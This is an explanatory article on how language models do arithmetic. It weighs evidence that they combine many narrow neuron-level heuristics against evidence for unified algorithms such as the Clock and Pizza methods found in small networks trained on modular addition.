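# Bags of heuristics versus unified algorithms in language model computation

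## Heuristics, algorithms and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Many models will complete "226 - 68 =" with 158, although nobody programmed arithmetic into them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reconstruct a network's computations from its internal activity. Researchers in this field have reached different conclusions about how a model produces that answer, sometimes when studying the same model. Three kinds of mechanism could produce it.

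The crudest way a model could subtract is with a lookup table, which stores input-output pairs with no rule connecting them. The model would have stored "226 - 68 = 158" during training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this to "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical machine that imitates intelligence by memorizing a huge table of inputs and outputs. A table just for subtracting whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, with no negative results, would need 501,501 entries.

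A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to some inputs and favors certain answers without computing the full function. In a bag of heuristics, the rules' contributions add up in no particular order. Suppose that, on a subtraction problem, one rule favors every number from 150 to 180, another favors numbers that end in 8, and another favors numbers from 140 to 165. Each rule favors dozens of numbers, but 158 is the only one that all three favor, so together they can single it out even though none of them performs subtraction.

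A unified algorithm is a single procedure that uses the same steps to produce the answer for every input in its range. Column subtraction is a familiar example. It solves 226 - 68 by borrowing ten and taking 8 from 16, borrowing again and taking 6 from 11, and bringing down the remaining 1. The same steps work for 731 - 254.

The difference matters most on inputs that nobody has tried. A lookup table is useless outside its entries, and a bag of heuristics may do well where many rules overlap and badly where the rules are weak or conflict. If the model runs a unified algorithm, someone who understands the algorithm can predict its answer to any sum in its range, including the wrong answers if the algorithm has a flaw. A single model may also contain more than one kind of mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz argue that asking which mechanism a model uses on a given task is more useful than assigning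 all language models to one kind.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which read text as tokens, or chunks from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as individual digits or letters. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000, so it receives "226 - 68 =" as four tokens: the two numbers, the minus sign and the equals sign. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this subtraction as its running example. The answer is also one token, so the model has to produce 158 in a single step and cannot work it out digit by digit in its output.

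Other models split numbers into tokens differently. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, report that the Qwen3 models mostly use one token per digit, while the Olmo3 models mainly group digits in threes. This difference affects which mechanisms are plausible, because column subtraction operates on digits, and a model that represents 226 as a single token would first have to recover its digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

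The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps one running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

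Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. Attention heads move information between positions. This is indispensable in the subtraction example, because the equals sign, where the model has to produce its answer, starts out with no trace of either number. The feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on each position separately, and they consist of thousands of neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading these neurons on which the bag-of-heuristics account relies. Leaving out a constant term, the output of an MLP layer is

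$$y = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the vector that comes in from the residual stream, $k_i$ is the "key" of neuron $i$, $v_i$ is its "value", and $f$ is a function that in the simplest case sets negative numbers to zero. The key acts as a pattern detector: the better the input matches it, the more strongly the neuron switches on. The value is a fixed vector, and the neuron writes more or less of it into the stream depending on the match.

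To test the idea, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, such as text that ends with a time range. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that actually followed the key's top fragment up to 3.5% of the time. This is far above chance (0.0004%), but most neurons still can't be interpreted this simply. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's combined output ranked first a token that no single neuron in it ranked first.

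After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts these into probabilities. Logits are the natural unit for measuring what a component contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component can easily add a set amount to a logit, whereas its effect on the probability depends on what the other components contribute. Adding 2 to a logit, for example, may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Apart from a rescaling step, every transformer computes its logits by adding up contributions. It would do so even if it were running a textbook algorithm, so finding that contributions add up doesn't show whether the model uses a bag of heuristics or a unified algorithm.

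### Ablation, patching, probes and faithfulness

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what breaks. A researcher might set to zero a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180, then check whether the model still answers 158. Some researchers substitute the component's average activity instead, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation shows that something depended on the component, but not what the component contributed. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model's state at the end of the prompt "The Colosseum is in" encodes that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark and that it states a location, and ablation can do damage by disturbing any of these. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because in some models backup components take over when the usual one fails. In one study, they restored about 70%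 of the lost effect.

Activation patching is a more selective method, in which the researcher saves part of the model's internal state on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. Nikankin and colleagues save the activity of one layer or attention head on "21 + 17 =" and insert it while the model processes "226 - 68 =". If the model becomes less likely to answer 158, the correct result, or more likely to answer 38, the result of the first prompt, that component matters to the calculation. The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can identify. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre in a prompt locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, but not those that process English.

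The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting activity from a wrong-answer run into a right-answer run tests whether a component is necessary, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two neurons could produce the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests only for necessity will miss both. A bag of overlapping heuristics could easily contain such pairs.

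Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that patching cannot show how the model behaves on prompts unlike the ones in the experiment. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of patching can lead to different interpretations. They also found tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt cause off-distribution behavior, meaning behavior on internal states or inputs unlike those in training.

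A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's internal state. For example, one could train a probe on the residual stream at the equals sign and see at which layer it begins to read "158". If the probe succeeds, the information is there in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. If the probe fails, it may be too simple to find information that is there. A probe that finds the last digit of 158 therefore does not establish that the model used that digit to compute the answer, which would take an intervention to show.

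Faithfulness is a score for an explanation. Once researchers have identified a circuit, the subset of components that they believe does the work on a task, they ablate everything else and measure how much of the model's performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues calculate it as

$$F(c) = \frac{S(c) - S(\emptyset)}{S(M) - S(\emptyset)}$$

Here $S$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. $S(M)$ is its value for the whole model, $S(c)$ its value when only the circuit is intact, and $S(\emptyset)$ its value when every component is replaced by its average. If the whole model scores 1, the circuit 0.9 and the fully averaged model 0.2, faithfulness is 0.7 divided by 0.8, or about 0.88.

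A high score shows that the circuit is enough to reproduce the behavior on the test prompts, but not how the circuit works. The entire model would score a perfect 1 while explaining nothing, so the circuit's size matters too. The choice of test prompts also limits what the score shows. Nikankin and colleagues evaluated their circuits on 100 arithmetic problems per operation, all of which the model had answered correctly, so their scores don't measure how well the circuits account for the model's mistakes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) divides the ablation itself into six choices, including the size of the units, the values that replace them and the token positions affected. Two circuits with the same score under different choices may not be equally good explanations.

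### Two meanings of "heuristic"

Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do most of their arithmetic with heuristics, each implemented by a neuron. The neuron fires on a narrow numerical pattern and, in the clearest cases, raises the logits of answers that fit the pattern. They compare the sums that activate a neuron most with the sums that fit a rule, and they assign the rule to the neuron if the overlap exceeds 0.6. A neuron labeled "results between 150 and 180" can therefore miss some of those results. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses "heuristic" in the same sense and sorts neurons by the type of rule (a range, a remainder, a digit pattern, an exact value) and by whether the rule concerns one operand, both operands or the result.

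Sasaki and colleagues use "heuristic" differently, to mean a cue that helps to predict a model's answer without implementing the correct rule. They ask models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One such cue is "choose the side with the larger number", which here gives the wrong answer, 110 cm. Formally, a comparison rule is a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair of quantities. This definition is broad enough to include a sound conversion procedure with one bug.

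Their own formula for the correct answer also shows how thin the line between a sum of heuristics and an algorithm can be. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the sizes of their units in meters. The first quantity is larger exactly when

$$\log\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log\frac{s_1}{s_2} > 0$$

With logarithms to base 10, the numbers in the example contribute about +1.96 and the units contribute -2, for a total of -0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Either term alone is a heuristic, because it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Adding them with equal weight gives the correct rule. Whether a model follows that rule depends on how finely it represents each term and how it weights them. Sasaki and colleagues found that coarser cues, such as which side has the larger number, predicted their models' preferences better than the exact total.

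A cue in this sense need not correspond to any particular neuron. Sasaki and colleagues support their account with interventions on the model's internal state, but they state that it does not uniquely identify the mechanism the model uses. The neuron sense is a more specific claim about the machinery and allows a more specific test, in which researchers remove the neurons that carry a rule and check whether performance drops most on the sums that fit the rule.

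### Invariant mechanisms

An invariant mechanism is an internal cause-and-effect relation that stays the same when the inputs or circumstances change. The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who calls a causal generalization invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes and sets the cause to a new value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, which Woodward co-wrote, gives the example of a spring. Under Hooke's law, the restoring force grows in proportion to the extension, and this holds over a range of extensions until the spring is stretched so far that it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range but fails where relativistic effects become important. Invariance is therefore a matter of degree, and a complete claim about it must include the range of changes. A neuron that reliably favors answers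 from 150 to 180 whenever the result lies in that range is invariant over a small set of arithmetic problems, while a borrowing step that works the same way for any digits would be invariant over nearly all arithmetic problems.

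## The case that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules

The most detailed evidence for the bag-of-heuristics view comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which Nikankin and colleagues posted in October 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They concluded that a language model reaches an answer by adding up small contributions from many neurons, each of which responds to its own numerical pattern, rather than by using a general method or recalling the answer from memory.

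Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. Most problems involved adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two whole numbers from 0 to 300, with remainders dropped, so that 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, while Pythia-6.9B gets 30% and 4%. The researchers developed their account on Llama3-8B and then repeated the main experiments on the other three models.

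### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

The search began with activation patching. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on another problem, and scored the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q(r')}{p(r')} + \frac{p(r)}{q(r)}\right) - 1$$

Here $r$ is the correct answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the other problem (38), and $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first ratio is 3, the second is 2, and the score is 1.5. Because the formula uses relative changes, the small rise in 38 counts for more than the large fall in 158. This made little difference to the results, since the same components ranked highest when the researchers used logits instead.

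In the resulting circuit, the first MLP layer works on each number separately and adds basic facts about it. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then carry information to the equals sign, with different heads copying from the first number, the second number and the operator. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs 20. Finally, the MLP layers in the second half of the model process the information at the equals sign. The circuit's faithfulness averages 0.96 and is lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

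To find where the answer appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer and position to pick the right answer from 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. The circuit's main components in those later layers are MLPs, so they inferred that the MLPs write the answer.

They then patched individual neurons in those layers and found that only a few had a large effect. When they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the rest with their average activity, the circuit still reproduced most of the model's performance. That is 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. Roughly 45% of an operation's important neurons were unique to it, so the researchers treated the four operations as four separate circuits.

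In this test they left the MLP layers in the first half of the model intact, so the result shows that 3,200 neurons can finish the calculation given what the earlier layers supply.

### Five kinds of rule

Next, the researchers ran the model on every pair of numbers and plotted each neuron's activity on a grid, with one number along each axis. Many of the plots had a recognizable pattern. A neuron that responds when the difference is between 150 and 180 produces a diagonal band, and one that responds when the first number is even produces stripes. The researchers used these plots to define five kinds of heuristic.

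| Kind | When the neuron responds | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Addition: results from 250 to 300 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Subtraction: results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Addition: results with a 6 in the tens place |
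| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtraction: favors the answer 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Division: 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Nikankin and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics, depending on what a neuron writes into the residual stream. They examined this with the logit lens, a technique that converts a vector from inside the model into token scores as if it were the final state. A direct heuristic responds to a pattern that involves both numbers and raises the logits of answers that fit. In a clean example, the ten numbers whose logits one addition neuron in layer 31 raises most are exactly 250 to 259. Other neurons are messier, such as a multiplication neuron for results from 150 to 180 that has 785 among its top ten.

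An indirect heuristic responds to just one of the numbers and need not favor any sensible answer. One neuron in layer 16 responds when either number is small, and its top tokens include 922, 169 and 322. The researchers suggest that such neurons produce features that later layers use. If so, part of the "bag" is ordered, because an indirect heuristic in layer 16 can affect the answer only through later components.

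The researchers then ran their overlap test on each neuron with every candidate rule. For example, with numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative results, about 4,200 of the roughly 45,000 possible subtractions fit the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". The test finds the 4,200 subtractions on which the neuron contributes most and labels the neuron with the rule if at least 60% of them fit it. For direct heuristics, the contribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by the score it gives the correct answer, so a neuron that fires on the right problems but gives higher scores to the wrong tokens doesn't get the label. A neuron can have several labels.

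By this method, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. A match is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. A neuron that responded at random would have an overlap of only about 0.09 with the 150-to-180 rule, so an overlap of 0.6 is strong evidence. But about half of all subtractions have an even first number, so a random neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule. The procedure also tests each neuron against many rules. The modulo family alone contains 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number examined.

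The researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 by hand to balance false labels against missed ones, and they acknowledge that the five kinds reflect patterns that people happen to recognize. They could not identify a pattern in the plots of the remaining 9% of neurons. Those neurons may follow rules that nobody thought to list, or do something else.

The share of labeled neurons can also fall well below 91%, depending on the operation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* applies the same method to a smaller set of Llama3-8B neurons that matter in word problems and code as well as in plain equations. The method labeled all the neurons for multiplication, 95% for subtraction, 76% for addition and 55% for division.

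### How the contributions add up to 158

The neurons' total support for an answer $r$ to "226 - 68 =" is

$$\text{support}(r) = \sum_n a_n(226, 68)\,\ell_n(r)$$

where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $\ell_n(r)$ is the score that its value vector gives to $r$. The neuron for results between 150 and 180, which is number 12,439 in layer 24, fires on this problem and raises 158 slightly. It does the same for 157 and 168, so it can't settle the matter alone.

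The table below uses invented numbers to show how four direct heuristics could together determine the answer. Each heuristic adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits its rule.

| Rule | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tens digit of the result is 5 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Last digit of the result is 8 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Result is even | 0 | +1 | +1 |
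| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The right answer wins by one point. Without the range rule it would still win, by 3 to 2, because the other rules already separate it from the wrong answers. Without the tens-digit rule it would tie with 168. In the real model, thousands of neurons take part and their contributions vary in size, but a rule's importance still depends on which wrong answers the other rules fail to exclude.

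### Removing the rules

If the account is right, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly lower accuracy on the problems that fit that heuristic. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues collected, for each heuristic, 100 problems that fit it and 100 that did not, then set all the neurons labeled with that heuristic to zero. For most heuristics, accuracy fell further on the problems that fit. On those problems, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

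Removing a whole rule therefore left most of the answers correct. The researchers give two explanations. First, some neurons have poor recall, meaning they don't activate on problems where their rule should apply, so removing them has no effect on those problems. Second, several unrelated rules support each answer, so the others can often make up for the loss of one, as in the invented example.

In a second experiment, they removed several rules at once. For each problem, they listed the rules that applied to the two numbers and the correct result. For "226 - 68 =", the list includes "the first number is even" and "the result is between 150 and 180". They then zeroed the neurons that best matched those rules and checked whether the answer changed. Accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. This happened in all four models, and the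 effect was stronger in the two Llama models than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

Using only the labels and the arithmetic, the researchers could pick out the neurons that a particular problem depends on without looking at the model's activity on that problem. This is the study's best evidence that the labels are meaningful, because labels that merely described coincidences in the plots would not have allowed it.

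### Why the model gets some problems wrong

A bag of heuristics should fail in characteristic ways. Nikankin and colleagues tested two possibilities on 50 problems that Llama3-8B answers correctly and 50 that it gets wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons were associated with the wrong answers than with the right ones, which is evidence against one of the possibilities, that too few rules apply to the hard problems.

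The other possibility was that enough rules apply but support the correct answer too weakly, either because neurons fail to fire when they should or because their value vectors give that answer a low score. The researchers added up the neurons' support for the correct answer on each problem. It was higher on the problems the model got right, but only slightly. They concluded that weak support is the main reason for the errors.

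That conclusion is more tentative than the rest of the study because the sample and the gap are both small. The measurement also ignores the support for competing answers. In the invented example, 158 wins because it has more support than 168, but it would lose if another neuron added 2 to 168, even with its own total unchanged. Explaining a particular mistake would require measuring support for the wrong answer too. The analysis does not do this, so it does not show that someone with a full list of the neurons could predict which sums the model will get wrong.

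### The rules during training

Models sometimes learn one way of doing a task and later replace it with another. To see whether this happens with arithmetic, the researchers studied Pythia-6.9B, because its developers have published copies of the model from many points in training. They analyzed the final version, from step 143,000, and earlier versions at intervals of 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest at which they judged the model good at arithmetic.

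The heuristics developed gradually during training. At each earlier checkpoint, some of the final neurons already had their final labels, and that share grew as training went on. Other heuristic neurons were present early and later lost their role, but the neurons that kept their role to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at each checkpoint.

The researchers then repeated the second knockout experiment at every checkpoint, on 50 correctly answered problems per operation. Removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero each time, while removing random heuristic neurons lowered it much less. On the project's web page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that another mechanism based on an algorithm is "unlikely".

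The result counts against the idea that Pythia-6.9B had a second mechanism that could produce answers independently, since its accuracy should then have survived the loss of the heuristics. But the analysis starts when the model can already do some arithmetic, so it can't show what happened earlier in training. Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic even after training. It gets 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% on division is less impressive than it looks, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. These checkpoints therefore show how a weak model acquires its rules. Llama3-8B, which gets 96% of subtractions right, may have gone through a stage that Pythia-6.9B never reached.

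### Steering the model to a chosen answer

Many kinds of damage can make a model get a calculation wrong, but making it give a particular wrong answer is harder. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to produce chosen wrong answers in Llama3-8B in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*. In their running example, "120 + 16 =", they aim to change the correct answer, 136, to 137.

They first used activation patching to select 320 neurons in the second half of the model. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on additions from 92.0% to 0.3%, whereas zeroing 320 random neurons had no noticeable effect. They then trained a linear classifier to read each digit of the result from the activity of the 320 neurons. It was right more than 90% of the time for each of the ones, tens and hundreds digits, and they used its weights to rank the neurons by importance for each digit.

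Du and colleagues tried to change a final 6 into a final 7 by setting the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activity on sums ending in 7. Across all pairs of digits, the last digit changed to the target in 81.4% of cases. Choosing last digits at random would produce the target about 10% of the time. The method worked in 68.1% of cases for the tens digit, but in only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons. For the last digit of subtractions, it worked in 61.4% of cases with 150 neurons. It also worked less often in other Llama models, succeeding on the last digit of sums in 49.4% of cases in Llama3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama3-70B.

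Du and colleagues also used the method to correct 213 of 388 sums in which the model had gotten the last digit wrong. Someone has to know the right digit to steer toward it, so this is not a practical way to improve a model's arithmetic. The result fits the failure analysis by Nikankin and colleagues, in which the model has the relevant neurons but they don't push hard enough toward the correct answer.

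Du and colleagues had much less success matching neurons to rules. They looked at the problems that activated each of the 320 neurons most, and only 66 neurons, or about 20%, matched any rule. This doesn't refute the figure of 91%, because they tried only rules about single digits of the result, not rules about ranges, remainders or the operands. But the classifier could read those same digits from the same neurons with over 90% accuracy. Much of the information about a digit must therefore lie in the combined activity of many neurons, including neurons that don't individually follow a rule about that digit, so a list that gives each neuron one rule would miss it.

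### Between memory and algorithm

Yonatan Belinkov, one of the four researchers behind *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, summarized the finding in a November 2025 talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025). He described the mechanism as "kind of in between" memorization and generalization, and suggested that the same might be true of language models beyond arithmetic. He still called the bag of heuristics a hypothesis.

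Research on how models learn long multiplication gives the hypothesis some separate support. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) found that accuracy was high for the first and last digits of a product and low for the middle digits. The last digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, a number ending in 4 times a number ending in 7 always ends in 8. The middle digits depend on many more digits. The models first learned shortcuts that use few digits and later learned more complicated ones, as one would expect if they were collecting rules rather than learning the procedure for multiplication.

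Most of the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B respond to the result of a calculation, so their input must already contain some information about that result. In the addition neurons that *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examines, nearly four in five of the labels for plain equations concern the result rather than the numbers in the problem. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 need not receive much information. If the residual stream represents the rough sizes of 226 and 68, the neuron can subtract one from the other and fire when the difference falls in that range. It is harder to see how a neuron could detect from rough sizes alone that a result is divisible by 8. Something has to combine the two numbers' remainders, and the label "responds to results divisible by 8" does not specify how.

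The knockout experiments show that the answer passes through the neurons for ranges, remainders and digits, and they make a separate backup mechanism unlikely. But they do not exclude a more orderly computation that feeds these neurons or that the neurons carry out together. If the model ran a general procedure and then wrote out the result through these neurons, removing the ones that fit 158 would still ruin the answer.

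Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose a computation of this kind in *Modular Arithmetic*. They report that separate groups of neurons handle the ones, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read and write each number as a single token. In their example, they take a model computing 347 + 231 = 578 and replace the activity of its ones-digit neurons with those neurons' activity on 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the answer changes, giving 573. In Llama3-8B, such interventions on addition problems produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

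Baeumel and colleagues inspected the top neurons in each group and found heuristics like those of Nikankin and colleagues. The type of heuristic usually matched the group's digit. For example, a neuron for even results belonged to the ones-digit group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds-digit group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits rather than an alternative to them, though they describe their inspection as a small, qualitative check.

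Some of the labels don't fit that proposal easily. The band from 150 to 180 spans several tens digits. Divisibility by 8 depends on a number's last three digits together, and one multiplication neuron in Llama3-8B responds to multiples of 13, which have no obvious use in digit-by-digit arithmetic. If the heuristics are fragments of something more general, it must involve more than working on one digit at a time.

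A model that writes each number as a single token must produce all three digits of the answer to 347 + 231 at once. Baeumel and colleagues point out that a model with one token per digit can begin with the 5 and leave the 7 and the 8 for later steps. Single-token models may store rules about whole results for this reason, and models that write digit by digit may need such rules less.

The steering experiments also hint at order among the rules. Du and colleagues changed a final 8 to a 7 in 99.9% of cases and a final 9 to a 0 in 99.4%, but a final 0 to a 4 in only 29.9% and a final 9 to a 4 in only 21.9%. The last digits behave roughly as if arranged in a circle, with 9 next to 0 and 4 far from both. There would be no reason to expect this if the model used ten independent rules, one for each last digit. Du and colleagues suspect a connection with *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*,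 in which Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a general procedure, the Clock algorithm.

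## The case that they use a general algorithm

The evidence for a general algorithm begins with networks far smaller than any language model. Researchers trained them only on modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, seven hours after 9 o'clock is 4 o'clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 modulo 12. Researchers recovered a complete procedure for this task from a network's weights, which gave them a specific algorithm to look for in language models.

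### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations like this one. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of that half right but stayed near chance on the other half, as a lookup table would. Its accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The researchers called this late jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

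Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, investigated what such a network has learned by the end of training. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorized those pairs quickly and began to answer the others correctly after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

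### Adding numbers as angles

The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, the frequency, it gives the number $a$ the angle $2\pi ka/p$. It adds the angles of the two inputs and then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. When $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$, this happens for every $k$ at once. (The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, which the formula leaves out.)

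With $k = 1$, each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so adding 9 and 7 modulo 12 means adding 270° and 210°. The total is 480°, which is a full turn plus 120°, and 120° is the position of 4.

A network stores an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, and has to combine them with the identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

The coordinates of 9 are (0, -1) and those of 7 are (-0.87, -0.5). The trigonometric identities combine these into (-0.5, 0.87), the coordinates of 120°. Beckmann and Queloz describe the network as scoring each candidate answer $c$ by, in effect, winding the clock back by $c$. The right answer brings the hand back to zero.

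On a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. In the table below, 4 scores 1 on the circle with $k = 1$, while 3 and 5 score 0.87. With a modulus of 113, the neighbors would score 0.998. Other frequencies solve this by placing neighboring numbers far apart. With $k = 5$, each hour is a turn of 150°, so 3 and 5 drop to -0.87.

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Total |
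|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | 0 | -0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | -1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 8 | -0.5 | 1 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 9 or 11 | -0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -3 |

Three circles are enough here to put 4 well ahead of everything else, and a large modulus does not need many more. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

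The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits, and 433 of its 512 neurons each worked almost entirely at a single frequency. The network's predictions got worse when any of the five was removed from the logits, but removing everything else cut the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) by 70%. The algorithm therefore describes what makes the network accurate, and the part it leaves out is mostly noise.

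Knowing the five frequencies, the researchers could look for them earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized answers and did not use these frequencies. Over the next 8,000, the circular algorithm gradually replaced memorization on the training problems, while performance on unseen problems stayed flat. The algorithm had already formed when the network lost its memorized answers and suddenly began to generalize.

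Weight decay, which keeps shrinking weights toward zero during training, drives the networks to replace the memorized answers. Without it or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), as summarized by Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), explains that weight decay favors the general circuit over memorization because the general circuit produces larger logits from weights of the same overall size. Nikankin and colleagues saw no comparable replacement in the part of Pythia-6.9B's training that they examined.

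### The Pizza algorithm

There is more than one general way to do modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. A version whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight learned a different method.

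That network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 240°. Doubling that angle gives 480°, or 120°, the position of 4. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 60°, which also doubles to 120°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is closest to. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name "Pizza".

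The two algorithms require different operations. The Clock has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy for a simple MLP to compute. They also have different weaknesses. The Pizza's score for each candidate on a circle is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The Clock's score is the same expression without the first factor. This factor shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint approaches the center. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The two pairs therefore can't be distinguished by their midpoint alone, even though their sums differ.

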